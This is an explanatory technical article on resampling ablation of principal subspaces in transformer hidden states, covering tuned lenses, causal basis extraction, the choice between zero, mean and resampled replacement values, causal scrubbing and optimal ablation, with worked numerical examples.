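# Resampling ablation of principal subspaces in transformer hidden states

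## What does it mean to edit part of a hidden state?

In resampling ablation of a principal subspace, a researcher runs a language model on one text and pauses it partway through. She replaces the part of the model's internal state that matters most to a readout of its prediction with the same part from a run on another, randomly chosen text, then lets the computation finish. The difference between the normal output and the new one is evidence about what the rest of the model does with the replaced part. The experiment belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations.

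### Hidden states and layers

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Most current language models are transformers. A transformer holds one vector, a list of numbers, for each token position and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. A position's vector after a given layer is a hidden state. In the largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, a hidden state has 1,600 entries, the stack has 48 layers and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens.

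A layer does not build the next hidden state from scratch. It adds an update to the old one:

h(ℓ+1) = h(ℓ) + F(h(ℓ))

Here h(ℓ) is the hidden state after layer ℓ, and F is the computation of the next layer (each layer has its own). F has two components. Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, which the formula doesn't show. A multi-layer perceptron, a small feed-forward network, transforms the vector at each position separately. Applying the equation repeatedly shows that the hidden state at any layer is the vector for the input token plus the sum of all the updates so far. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, treat this result as central to the whole field.

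Because the layers run in order, we can split the model between any two consecutive layers. M≤ℓ denotes the layers up to and including ℓ, and M>ℓ denotes the later layers and the final step that turns a vector into probabilities. Running M≤ℓ on a text gives its hidden states, and running M>ℓ on those gives the ordinary output, but M>ℓ can run on any vectors of the right length. Editing a hidden state means changing h(ℓ) after M≤ℓ has run and before M>ℓ starts.

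Suppose the edit adds some vector d to h(ℓ). Later layers only add to the hidden state, so d is still in the sum at the end of the stack. Those layers also receive a different input, so their updates change too, and the final hidden state changes by d plus the changes in every later update. The edit can also alter the hidden states at later positions through attention, but never those at earlier positions.

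### Directions and subspaces

Editing part of a hidden state requires a way to divide the vector into parts. Dividing it by entries, for example by keeping the first thousand and changing the rest, is a poor choice because no operation in the running sum singles out individual entries. As Barez and colleagues explain, a meaningful quantity may therefore lie along any direction.

The geometry is easiest to see when a hidden state has only two entries and can be drawn on paper as an arrow from the origin. A direction is an arrow of length one, also drawn from the origin. A perpendicular from the tip of the hidden state to the line through the direction meets that line at the orthogonal projection of the hidden state onto the direction. The perpendicular itself is what remains of the hidden state after the projection is subtracted.

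If the hidden state is (2, 1) and the direction is (0.6, 0.8), the hidden state's value along the direction is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. The projection is twice the direction, (1.2, 1.6), and the remainder is (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to the direction. Changing the value along this one direction from 2 to 5, while keeping the remainder, changes both entries of the hidden state, which becomes (3, 4) + (0.8, −0.6) = (3.8, 3.4).

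With more entries the same thing works for several directions at once. A subspace is the set of all vectors that one can build from a few chosen directions by scaling and adding them. Its complement contains everything at right angles to it. If the chosen directions v₁, …, vₖ have length one and are at right angles to each other, the projection of h onto the subspace is

Ph = ⟨h, v₁⟩v₁ + … + ⟨h, vₖ⟩vₖ

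where ⟨h, v⟩ is the value of h along v, computed as above. Every hidden state then splits in exactly one way into Ph, its part in the subspace, and h − Ph, its part in the complement. An edit to the subspace changes the first and leaves the second alone. Ten directions in a hidden state of 1,600 entries leave a complement of 1,590 dimensions, so even an edit to the "most important" part keeps most of the vector as it was.

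This arithmetic holds whatever the hidden state represents. Interpreting a direction requires a further assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, that a concept corresponds to a direction and the value along it measures how strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues find support for a weak version, in which this is true of some concepts, and substantial evidence against extending it to all of them.

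### Reading a prediction from a middle layer

To find which part of a middle layer's hidden state matters to the prediction, we need a way to get a prediction from that layer. A lens is a function that does this by turning an intermediate hidden state into a distribution over next tokens.

The simplest is the logit lens, which dates from 2020. It applies the model's own last step to a hidden state from further down:

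LogitLens(h) = LayerNorm[h] · W

LayerNorm shifts and rescales the entries of a vector to a standard mean and spread, then applies a learned adjustment. W, the unembedding matrix, turns the result into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The logit lens skips all the remaining layers, as if their updates were zero. It can still give sensible guesses partly because each layer adds its update to the hidden state, whose format therefore tends to stay roughly the same from layer to layer.

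They do not always keep it. In BLOOM 560M, for example, the logit lens gives a very high probability at many layers to the token that the model has just taken in, which is seldom a good guess at the next one. The tuned lens corrects for the change of format with a learned affine map, that is, a matrix multiplication followed by the addition of a fixed vector:

TunedLens(h) = LayerNorm[Ah + b] · W

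Each layer has its own A and b. Training adjusts only these, not the model's weights, to bring the lens's distribution as close as possible to the model's final output on ordinary text. If A is the identity matrix and b is zero, the tuned lens is the same as the logit lens.

"Close" here means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

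KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

The sum runs over all outcomes x, which for a language model are the tokens in its vocabulary. The result is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. If P gives two tokens 50% each and Q gives them 75% and 25%, KL(P ‖ Q) is about 0.21 bits. Swapping P and Q gives about 0.19 bits, so the order matters and KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. When training the tuned lens, P is the model's final output and Q is the lens's distribution. The same formula measures the effect of an edit, where P is the output before the edit and Q is the output after it.

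### Why a readout needs a causal check

A tuned lens is a kind of probe, which is a small model trained to predict something from a network's activations (the intermediate numbers the network computes). A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but Elazar and colleagues point out in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) that this is no evidence either way about whether the network uses it.

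It is easy to see how the two can come apart. Imagine a layer that holds the topic of a text along two directions, where later layers take the topic from one of them and ignore the other. A lens fitted to match the final output may lean on either copy, since both predict the output equally well. Erasing the ignored copy would then upset the lens and leave the model's answer untouched. Barez and colleagues count both the logit lens and the tuned lens as correlational for this reason. (A newer readout, the Jacobian lens, instead starts from the average effect that small changes in a hidden state have on the final one.)

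Studies of image classifiers provide some evidence that the gap is real. In *Much Easier Said than Done*, Hayne and colleagues (2022) disabled groups of units in four networks and found only a weak relationship between the units that probes picked out and the units whose removal did damage. Those networks are not transformers, and we can't estimate from this result how often a lens on a language model would be wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns more generally that probing, and even some causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks with random weights.

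The remedy is to change the information and measure the effect on the output. Amnesic probing does this by projecting the hidden state onto the complement of a probe's direction, which sets its value along that direction to zero, and then measuring how much worse the model performs. A drop alone proves little, because any kind of damage might cause one. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) therefore adds the conditions that the drop should exceed the one caused by removing an equal amount of random information, and that restoring the target information should bring performance close to its old level. The absence of a drop is also ambiguous, because the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

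### What goes in place of the old value

Replacing part of a model's activations to see what depends on it is called ablation. The word suggests cutting something out, but, as *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) notes, a transformer has no null value for a component's output, so an ablation has to write something in. There are three common choices:

- Zero ablation puts in the number zero.
- Mean ablation puts in the average of the original value over a dataset.
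- Resampling ablation puts in the value that the model computes at the same place on a different input.

In resampling ablation, the base input is the text whose hidden state the researcher edits, and the donor input is the text that supplies the replacement. The procedure here uses a randomly chosen donor, though some researchers pair each base input with a donor that differs from it in one chosen respect.

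*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats zero, mean and resampling ablation as draws from a distribution of replacement values. The distribution is a single point at zero for zero ablation, a single point at the mean for mean ablation, and the full spread of values over the donor inputs for resampling. Zero is not inherently more neutral than the other replacements. It is an arbitrary value to the model, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) observes, and a component's resting value may not be zero.

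The choice of replacement values matters more in some experiments than in others. In one comparison in *Through the Looking Glass*, zeros, means and resampled values gave results within seven percentage points of each other when they replaced the components that a prediction needed. When the experiment kept those components and replaced everything else, the prediction was preserved in 33% of cases with zeros, 5% with means and 3% with resampled values.

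### Natural parts and natural wholes

Running a model on a large amount of ordinary text and collecting the hidden states after layer ℓ gives a sample from the distribution of hidden states at that layer. A hidden state is on-distribution if it is plausible under that distribution. For example, if the value along some direction lies between 4 and 6 on every text, a hidden state with the value 0 along that direction is off-distribution, and the later layers may respond to it in ways they never do in normal use.

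However, checking each part separately is not enough. Some adults are 1.95 metres tall and some weigh 45 kilograms, but hardly anyone is that tall and that light. The distributions of height alone and weight alone are marginal distributions. The combination is implausible under the joint distribution, which covers height and weight together.

Suppose that 40% of a population are tall and heavy, 40% short and light, 10% tall and light, and 10% short and heavy. If we create imaginary people by combining the height of one random person with the weight of another, half of them are still tall and half are still heavy, so both marginal distributions are unchanged. But 25% are now tall and light, up from 10%. The KL divergence from the joint distribution to the mixed one measures how much dependence between height and weight the mixing destroyed, here about 0.28 bits. This is the mutual information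 between height and weight, which is zero only when the two are independent.

When a hidden state's subspace part comes from one text and its complement comes from another, each part may be ordinary, but the combined vector may be one that the model would never produce.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) introduced both the tuned lens and this procedure. It applied the procedure to the subspace found by causal basis extraction, a search for the directions on which a lens depends most. Resampling ablation itself comes from *Causal Scrubbing*, a method for testing explanations of how a network works, which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published in 2022.

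## How is the principal subspace found and swapped?

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky et al., 2023) uses causal basis extraction (CBE) to find the principal subspace before swapping it. The search takes more computation than the swap, which is one line of arithmetic.

### Scoring a direction

CBE builds on amnesic probing, which gives a single direction. Belrose and colleagues wanted many, so they borrowed an idea from principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical method that finds the direction along which a dataset varies most, then the direction of greatest variance at right angles to the first, and so on. CBE also finds directions one at a time, but it ranks them by their effect on a lens instead of by variance.

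To measure the effect of a direction v, CBE erases it from a hidden state h by mean ablation:

r(h, v) = h + ⟨h̄ − h, v⟩v

Here h̄ is the average hidden state over a dataset, and v has length one. After the erasure, every token has the same value along v, so that value carries no information about the text.

Belrose and colleagues use the mean instead of zero because a lens may rely on a value that barely changes, in effect using it as a constant. Setting that value to zero would ruin the lens's predictions and make the direction look informative, even though setting it to its mean would change almost nothing.

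The influence of v is the average change in the lens's output when v is erased:

σ(v; f) = E[KL(f(h) ‖ f(r(h, v)))]

f is the lens, and the average E runs over hidden states from ordinary text. No correct answers enter the formula. It compares the lens's output with the same lens's output after the erasure, and a change for the better counts as much as a change for the worse.

Because influence is an average over tokens, it can't distinguish rare large effects from common small ones. If erasing a direction changes the prediction by 3 bits on one token in a hundred and does nothing on the rest, its influence is 0.03 bits. A direction whose erasure changes the prediction by 0.03 bits on every token has the same influence.

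### Searching for the rest

The search then runs as follows:

1. Find the direction v₁ with the largest influence.
2. Find the direction v₂ with the largest influence among all those at right angles to v₁.
3. Continue in the same way, keeping each new direction at right angles to all the earlier ones, until there are k directions.
4. Sort the k directions by influence, from largest to smallest.

Without the right angles, the second search would simply return v₁ again.

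This search is greedy, meaning it makes the best choice at each step and never revisits it. With a perfect optimizer, influence would never rise from one step to the next, because each step searches a smaller set of directions. In practice, Belrose and colleagues sometimes saw it rise, because the influence function has many local peaks and an optimizer can stop at a low one, then find a higher one in a later step. The final sort puts the directions back in order of influence.

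They ran each search with L-BFGS, a standard optimization method that estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients. They computed the influence on a fixed batch of 131,072 tokens from the validation set of the Pile, a large and varied text collection. They started the searches from the singular vectors of the lens, roughly the directions its matrix responds to most strongly, which was faster than starting from random points.

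The method needs one search per direction, and a full basis has one direction for each entry in the hidden state. Pythia 410M, a language model from the research group EleutherAI, has 24 layers and hidden states with 1,024 entries. A full basis for every layer would therefore take 24,576 searches, and those within a layer must run one after another. Belrose and colleagues name the amount of computation as a limitation and suggest optimizing a k-dimensional subspace at each iteration instead of a single direction.

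That change might also give a different answer as well as a faster one. σ scores each direction by erasing it alone, but the ten directions that do the most damage individually need not span the ten-dimensional subspace that does the most damage as a whole. PCA avoids this problem because variances add up across its directions, so taking the largest at each step gives the largest total, whereas KL divergences don't add up that way.

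Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the iterative search "expensive and unstable" and replace its thousand searches with one singular value decomposition. They multiply the tuned lens's matrix A by Σ^½, the square root of the hidden states' covariance matrix, which records how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together. Decomposing the product gives a set of vectors, and multiplying these by Σ^½ gives the directions. The result reflects both how the lens responds to a direction and how much the hidden states vary along it. However, the method leaves out the LayerNorm, unembedding matrix and softmax that come after A in the lens.

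### Do the directions matter to the model?

Belrose and colleagues tested the CBE directions on the model as well as on the lens. They ran the model on a sample of texts and stored the hidden states after layer ℓ. They then mean-ablated one direction at a time, at every position of a text at once, and ran the remaining layers. Finally, they computed the KL divergence between the normal output and the new one and averaged it over positions.

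At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model had a Spearman correlation of 0.89, where 1 means that the two rankings agree completely. More importantly, no direction had a large influence on the lens and a small one on the model. Such a direction would have appeared if the lens had relied on a copy of some information that the later layers don't use.

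The model was somewhat more sensitive than the lens. Even the directions with the least influence on the lens changed the model's output by at least 2 × 10⁻³ bits, which is about the effect of changing a prediction between two tokens from 50–50 to 52.6–47.4. This is small, but hundreds of directions have at least this much effect, so the complement of the principal subspace clearly affects the output.

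I would be a mistake to read the 0.89 as a pure measure of agreement between lens and model.

 

Setting a value to its mean changes the hidden state more along high-variance directions, and this larger change affects both the lens and the model. That would produce some correlation even if the two responded to quite different things. Testing random directions with matching variances would show how much of the 0.89 correlation comes from this effect.

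Ablating every position at once also lets effects accumulate in the model but not in the lens, because the lens's prediction at a position depends only on the hidden state there. The model's prediction also depends, through attention, on earlier positions where the same direction has been ablated. This may explain part of the model's greater sensitivity.

Li and Janson used their approximate directions in a related test to compare the tuned lens with one of their own. Their lens keeps the model's later multi-layer perceptrons but replaces the outputs of its later attention layers with learned constants. At every layer, the size of the changes in their lens tracked the size of the changes in the model significantly better than changes in the tuned lens did. A principal subspace depends on the lens used to find it, so a more faithful lens could give a different subspace.

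### The swap, step by step

With the directions in hand, the swap at layer ℓ has five steps:

1. Take the ten directions with the largest influence and make them the columns of a matrix V.
2. Run M≤ℓ on the base input and take the hidden state h at one token position.
3. Draw a donor input at random from the dataset, run M≤ℓ on it and take a hidden state h′.
4. Compute the swapped hidden state, h̃ = h + VVᵀ(h′ − h).
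5. Put h̃ in the place of h and run M>ℓ.

In the fourth step, multiplying h′ − h by Vᵀ gives its ten coordinates along the chosen directions, and multiplying those by V gives a vector with the same dimension as h. VVᵀ is therefore the projection P onto the principal subspace, and the result is the donor's component in the subspace, Ph′, plus the base's component in the complement, h − Ph.

A small example has three entries and only one direction, v = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Let the base hidden state be h = (2, 1, 5) and the donor hidden state h′ = (−1, −2, 4). The difference h′ − h is (−3, −3, −1), and its value along v is −3 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8 = −4.2. Multiplying v by −4.2 gives (−2.52, −3.36, 0), and adding this to h gives

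h̃ = (−0.52, −2.36, 5)

h̃ has the donor's value along v, −2.2, and the base's remainder, (0.8, −0.6, 5). Its first two entries match neither hidden state, because v has nonzero components in both of those entries. The third entry is still 5, and the donor's 4 has no effect.

Mean ablation uses the same formula, with the average h̄ in place of h′. If the average value along v were 1, mean ablation would give (1.4, 0.2, 5) for this base input, regardless of the donor.

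VVᵀ depends only on the subspace, not on which directions span it, so once the top ten directions are chosen, their order doesn't matter. The values along all ten come from the same donor hidden state, so the model has produced that combination before.

Belrose and colleagues edited one token position at a time and averaged the results over positions. They applied the swap at each layer of Pythia 160M, using principal subspaces from both the logit lens and the tuned lens, and compared how the lens's output and the model's output changed. The check on Pythia 410M instead ablated single directions by setting them to their mean values, at all positions together. It is good evidence that CBE finds directions the model depends on, but only indirect evidence about a swap of ten directions at one position.

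#### Which position supplies the donor values?

Belrose and colleagues choose the donor input uniformly at random but don't specify which of its token positions supplies h′. Their phrase "corresponding subspace" suggests the same position as in the base input, but a random position would also fit their description. The documentation for the accompanying software, FAR AI's *Tuned Lens* (2023), doesn't clarify this, because its reference pages cover lenses, unembedding, plotting and loading but not the causal experiments.

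The choice of donor position could matter near the start of a text. *J Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, an attempt to reproduce the Jacobian lens, refitted the lens while skipping the first 32 positions, which improved its median rank for the target token at early layers from 8,320 to 408. This suggests that hidden states at the first positions differ from the others. If so, a donor value from the first token might be unsuitable for the five-hundredth, and matching positions would avoid that problem.

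#### Why ten directions?

Belrose and colleagues give no reason for choosing ten directions. Hidden states in Pythia 160M have 768 dimensions, so the swap replaces 1.3% of them. Swapping too few directions would leave much of what the lens depends on unchanged in the complement. If all 768 were swapped, the entire hidden state would be replaced, and the base input could affect the prediction only through attention to other positions.

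Repeating the swap with different numbers of directions would show whether its results depend on the arbitrary choice of ten. *ScopeSAE* (2026) makes a similar comparison, using a small subspace built for each token from gradients, which are the directions in which a small change to the hidden state most affects a given quantity. The first direction comes from the gradient of the prediction loss and the others from the gradients of the logits of the most probable next tokens, all adjusted to be at right angles to each other. The experiment splits the error of an approximate hidden state into parts inside and outside this subspace, then adds back one part at a time. Adding the inside part lowered the loss by 0.111 with one direction and by 0.128 with four, while adding the outside part raised it by 0.330 and 0.351 respectively. The conclusion doesn't depend on the number of directions, at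 least between one and four.

### Effect and variance

Elsewhere in the literature, "principal" usually refers to PCA and therefore to variance. For example, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found a character-count subspace in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. They were studying how the model decides when to break a line in fixed-width text, which requires tracking the number of characters since the last line break.

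They averaged the hidden states after layer 2 over all tokens with the same character count, for each count from 1 to 150, and applied PCA to the 150 averages. Six directions captured 95% of the variance in these averages. Six directions would capture far less of the variation between the hidden states of individual tokens, because averaging removes most of the variation unrelated to the count, such as differences in word meaning.

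Gurnee and colleagues then tested the subspace causally by setting it to zero, which had a large effect on the loss only where the next token was a line break. In a prompt whose last line had 42 characters, they also replaced the average for the current count with the average for other counts, inside the six-dimensional subspace at three early layers and the last two tokens. This was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

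Both methods end with a causal test, but they find their directions differently. Gurnee and colleagues began with a variable, the character count, and looked for the directions along which the average activations for its values differ. CBE doesn't start from a variable, so its ten directions have no labels. It could also miss a subspace like the one for character count, because line breaks are a small share of tokens in most text, and a subspace that matters only for them may have a low average influence.

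Gurnee and colleagues warn that a subspace found by PCA may share its dimensions with many unrelated features. This warning applies to both methods, but they consider the risk smaller in their case because the character count is active on nearly all tokens.

In some networks, variance is a good guide to a swap's effect. *Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2026) reports swaps between datasets in TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. At the twelfth of its 24 blocks, swapping the 64 highest-variance directions produced 59–95% of the effect of swapping all 192. Random subspaces of the same size produced 6–39%, and the 64 lowest-variance directions produced at most 2%. Part of this advantage is expected because a swap along a high-variance direction moves the hidden state further.

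### Outlier dimensions

Many language models have a few outlier dimensions, entries of the hidden state that vary far more than the rest. Belrose and colleagues found that two of them appear at layer 4 of Pythia 12B and dominate the covariance of the hidden states. The first two directions PCA finds in these hidden states would therefore be little more than the two outliers, whether or not they affected the prediction much.

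Methods that account for the network's response can avoid this. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) introduced *principal relevant component analysis*, which combines the activations with a measure of how the output responds to them. It can ignore a direction of high variance if the output doesn't change along it.

A high-variance direction can still be important, though. Belrose and colleagues cite earlier work in which ablating an outlier direction drastically harmed performance. One possible reason is LayerNorm, which divides each entry of a hidden state by the standard deviation of the entries. If a hidden state has 1,000 entries, one equal to 300 and the others close to 1 or −1, the large entry raises the standard deviation to about 9.5. If an ablation reduces that entry to 30, the standard deviation falls to about 1.4, and the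 other entries come out of LayerNorm about seven times larger than before.

Outliers can affect CBE too, because mean ablation can carry the fluctuations of one entry into another. Consider a hidden state with two entries, x and y, which vary independently around zero with standard deviations of 1 and 10. A simple lens for two tokens uses x as the difference between their logits and ignores y. PCA picks y, whose erasure doesn't change the lens's output. If x is erased, the mean squared change in the logit difference is 1. Erasing the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) instead replaces x with (x − y)/2, and the fluctuations of y raise the mean squared change to about 25. CBE would therefore favor the diagonal over x.

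CBE would therefore begin with a direction near the diagonal. Its second direction must be at right angles to the first, so the two together span both entries. The principal subspace then includes the outlier, even though the outlier doesn't affect the lens's output. Real lenses are more complicated. Measuring the overlap between the top ten directions and the outlier dimensions would show how often this happens in Pythia.

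A lens can also depend on outliers. In *J Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, the Jacobian lens seemed at one point to beat the logit lens, but its top five predictions were all generic filler such as commas and spaces. Only nine different tokens ranked first across 60 test prompts, and the weights behind them traced back to two of GPT-2's three known outlier dimensions. CBE would correctly find the directions that matter to such a lens, but those directions would tell us little about how the model makes specific predictions.

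### Other ways to choose a subspace

Distributed alignment search also selects directions by effect, but it starts from a hypothesis about a variable. It trains a subspace so that swapping it between two inputs changes the model's answer as the hypothesis predicts. The trained subspace may fail on new examples, or it may encode something other than the intended variable. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), which studies how a model compares numbers, reports both problems. With 16 training examples, swapping the subspace gave the predicted answer on all of them but on only 69% of new ones, and the study moved to 128 examples. At one place in the model, it used a principal component instead because the trained direction partly encoded the result of the comparison rather than the number itself.

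In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2026) divide the whole space into orthogonal subspaces without using a hypothesis or a lens. Their method, neighbor distance minimization, relies on many features being mutually exclusive. The previous token, for example, can't be both "the" and "a". When a subspace holds a single group of such features, the hidden states projected onto it lie along a few lines, and most of them have a close neighbour. Mixing parts of two groups in one subspace spreads the points out, so their neighbours are further away.

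The method rotates the space to minimize the distances to the nearest neighbours. It also measures the mutual information between subspaces during training and merges pairs that depend strongly on each other. In an artificial model with two groups of 20 features in 12 dimensions, it recovered the two subspaces almost perfectly.

Huang and Hahn then tested neighbor distance minimization on GPT-2 Small with five pieces of information, such as the identity of the previous token, whose role in the model was known from earlier studies. They swapped one subspace at a time between inputs that differed in that information and measured how concentrated the effect was in a few subspaces. On their scale, where 0 means an even spread and values above 0.6 count as satisfactory, their method averaged 0.71. Two versions of PCA scored 0.38 and 0.32, and a random division scored 0.21. The alternatives had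 to use the subspace sizes that neighbor distance minimization had chosen, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

These subspaces come closer to being the model's variables, but the method doesn't rank them by their importance to the prediction. CBE ranks its directions this way, but nothing in it keeps a variable's dimensions together. If a variable occupies five dimensions and only two are influential enough to reach the top ten, the swap replaces the values in those two with the donor's and leaves the base input's values in the other three.

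## Why take the replacement values from another input?

Any vector could replace the donor's hidden state h′ in the swap formula, h̃ = h + VVᵀ(h′ − h). A vector of zeros would be simpler, and Belrose and colleagues already use the average hidden state h̄ when they search for the directions. They use donor values for the swap because values the model generated itself should keep the hidden state fairly close to its usual distribution. Most of the argument for donor values comes from causal scrubbing, where the method originated.

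### What causal scrubbing tests

Causal scrubbing tests a proposed explanation of which parts of a network matter to some behaviour and what quantity each part computes. If the explanation is right, a researcher can replace a part's activation with the one from any other input that has the same value of that quantity, and the model should perform about as well. If the explanation implies that a part doesn't matter, she draws the other input at random. Redwood Research scores the result by the percentage of the loss recovered. If the intact model has a loss of 2 on the correct labels and 10 on randomly shuffled labels, and the scrubbed model has a loss of 4, the explanation recovers 75%.

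Researchers can also use this method to test whether a feature lies in a certain subspace. They resample the complement of that subspace, and the claim passes the test if the model maintains its performance.

Redwood Research argued for resampling as a test of parts that supposedly don't matter. Belrose and colleagues instead resample the part that matters, keep the complement and expect the output to change. We should therefore check whether each of Redwood's arguments still applies when a researcher chose the resampled part because it matters.

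### Three objections to zeros and means

The first objection is that replacing activations with zeros or means takes the model off its distribution in an unprincipled way. If a module's activations have two entries, we can plot them as a cloud of points. Both the origin and the mean may lie outside this cloud. If the points form a ring, for instance, their mean is in the empty middle. Redwood Research makes a partial exception for models trained with dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training. Zeros are not new to such a model, although how it processes them is rarely clear.

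Belrose and colleagues chose means over zeros for their search because a lens may use a nearly constant value as a bias term. Suppose such a value always lies between 9.9 and 10.1, the lens adds half of it to the logit of one of two tokens, and each token has a probability of 50% when the value is exactly 10. Setting the value to zero lowers the logit by 5, which reduces that token's probability to 0.7% and changes the prediction by 2.6 bits. Setting it to the mean changes the prediction by less than 0.0005 bits, and using a donor's value changes it by less than 0.002 bits. This is an argument against zeros only, because the mean works at least as well here as a donor's value.

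The second objection is that zeros and means can shift measured performance unpredictably. Redwood Research imagines a model that predicts a number and has a module that is unimportant on the data under study. The model happens to give larger answers when this module is set to its mean activation, and training never corrected this because the mean is off-distribution. If mean ablation raises every answer by 10, it doubles the error on examples where the model already guesses 10 too high, which makes the module seem helpful. It also removes the error on examples where the model guesses 10 too low, and there the module seems harmful.

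Belrose and colleagues use measures that don't depend on the correct answers, so such a shift can't make a part look harmful. It can still make a part with no real role appear to have one.

The third objection is that zeros and means remove variation that the model may depend on. Redwood Research describes a model with three modules, M1, M2 and M3, trained with dropout. The model normally uses M1 and M2, but when dropout removes M2, it uses M3 instead and does almost as well. Suppose that M2's average output is zero, so that zero and mean ablation are the same. Ablating M2 then has the same effect as dropout. The model uses M3, and performance hardly changes, so a researcher who had claimed that M2 is irrelevant would consider the claim confirmed. Resampling gives M2 values from another input, which resemble its normal output, so the model keeps using them and performs significantly worse.

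Removing variation can also make a model look better than it is. When one neuron represents two variables, their interference adds an error to the output. In its explanation of such a neuron, Redwood Research treats the error as unexplained and resamples it. This assigns the errors to the wrong examples, but their average size doesn't change and the loss stays roughly the same. If the errors average zero, mean ablation would remove them, and the scrubbed model would outperform the real one.

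This last objection also applies to the principal subspace. Its ten values vary from text to text, and the later layers presumably respond to this variation. Mean ablation gives those layers the same ten values for every text, whereas the swap lets the values vary as usual but breaks their connection with the text.

### How far each replacement moves the hidden state

Resampling has a cost that is easy to calculate. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the hidden states and P the projection onto the principal subspace. The trace of PΣP, which is the sum of its diagonal entries, is the total variance of the hidden states within the subspace. Mean ablation moves a hidden state by P(h̄ − h), so the expected squared distance is

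E‖P(h̄ − h)‖² = tr(PΣP)

For resampling, we can write the movement as the donor's deviation from the mean minus the base's:

P(h′ − h) = P(h′ − h̄) − P(h − h̄)

Squaring the length and taking the expectation gives

E‖P(h′ − h)‖² = tr(PΣP) + tr(PΣP) − 2E⟨P(h′ − h̄), P(h − h̄)⟩ = 2 tr(PΣP)

The last expectation is zero because the donor and the base are independent and both deviations average zero. Resampling therefore moves the hidden state twice as far as mean ablation in expected squared distance, or about 1.4 times as far in root-mean-square distance. If the donor resembles the base, the last expectation is positive and the hidden state moves less.

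Zero ablation moves the hidden state by −Ph, with an expected squared distance of tr(PΣP) + ‖Ph̄‖². Along a single direction with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, the expected squared distance is 9 when the value is replaced with the mean, 18 when it is replaced with a donor's value, and 109 when it is set to zero. If the mean were 1, zero ablation would give 10, which is less than the 18 from resampling.

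A small change to a hidden state can still give it a value the model never produces. Suppose the value along a direction is 1 on half of all texts and −1 on the other half. Mean ablation moves every hidden state by 1, to 0, which the model never produces. Resampling leaves half of them unchanged and moves the rest by 2, so they all have values the model does produce. Mean ablation also reduces the variance in the subspace to zero, which tends to shorten the whole vector, and LayerNorm then scales up what is left.

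The factor of two matters when we compare measured effects. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in the logits. If the later layers respond about linearly, resampling a subspace will seem to have twice the effect of mean-ablating it, even though both remove the same information about the base input. So a larger effect under resampling does not by itself show that resampling detected something mean ablation missed.

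### Deletion, spoofing and the best constant

The strongest case against resampling is in Li and Janson's work on optimal ablation. They want to measure the importance of a component, and they define it by how well the model could have done at a task without it. Replacing the component's value can harm the model in two ways:

- Deletion removes information about the input that later computation would have used.
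- Spoofing inserts information that is wrong. The new value may lead the model to treat the input as a different one, or it may contradict what the rest of the model still holds, so that later activations become incoherent.

Only deletion belongs in a measure of importance, on their view, because spoofing depends on what the researcher has put in.

Their example is a classifier with two possible inputs. It relies entirely on one component to tell them apart, and it gives each input its own label with 100% probability. If the component's information is removed and the model responds sensibly, it gives each label 50%, and the KL divergence from its normal output is 1 bit. If the component instead takes its value from the other input, the model gives the wrong label 100% and the divergence is infinite. If the model normally gave the correct label 99% instead of 100%, the two divergences would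 be 0.9 and 6.5 bits.

In this example, the model itself produces the inserted value. Since the model relies on nothing else, the resulting state may be entirely natural. So proving that a swapped hidden state is on-distribution would not rule out spoofing.

Optimal ablation replaces the component with a single constant, the same for every input, chosen to do as little harm as possible. Let M(X, a) be the model's output on input X with the component set to a, let M(X) be the normal output, and let L be the loss between them, here the KL divergence. The expected loss for a constant a is

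g(a) = E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]

and the optimal constant a* is the one that minimizes g. There is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

They then prove that no replacement independent of the input can do better. Let the replacement be a random value A, drawn without regard to X. Suppose A takes some particular value a. Because A is independent of X, this reveals nothing about the input, and the expected loss is simply g(a). The expected loss overall is the average of g(A) over the possible values of A. Every one of these is at least g(a*), and an average can't be smaller than the smallest number in it. So

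E[g(A)] ≥ g(a*)

In zero and mean ablation, A has only one possible value. In resampling, A is the component's value on a random donor input, so the result also applies to swapping a principal subspace, where A is the ten donor coordinates.

Li and Janson conclude that any loss above g(a*) is due entirely to spoofing, because the optimal constant achieves a lower loss without providing any more information about the input. The optimal constant is the mean when the output depends linearly on the component, with coefficients independent of its value, and the loss is the squared distance between outputs. Transformers are far from linear, so the mean can be an arbitrarily poor choice.

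The proof is sound, but the loss that remains under the optimal constant may still include some spoofing, as Li and Janson acknowledge, because every possible value might convey something to the model. The constant also needn't be a value that the model ever produces. And although it contains no information about the particular input, it can contain information about the task. If every prompt ends where a name should come next, a constant fitted to those prompts can help the later layers predict a name.

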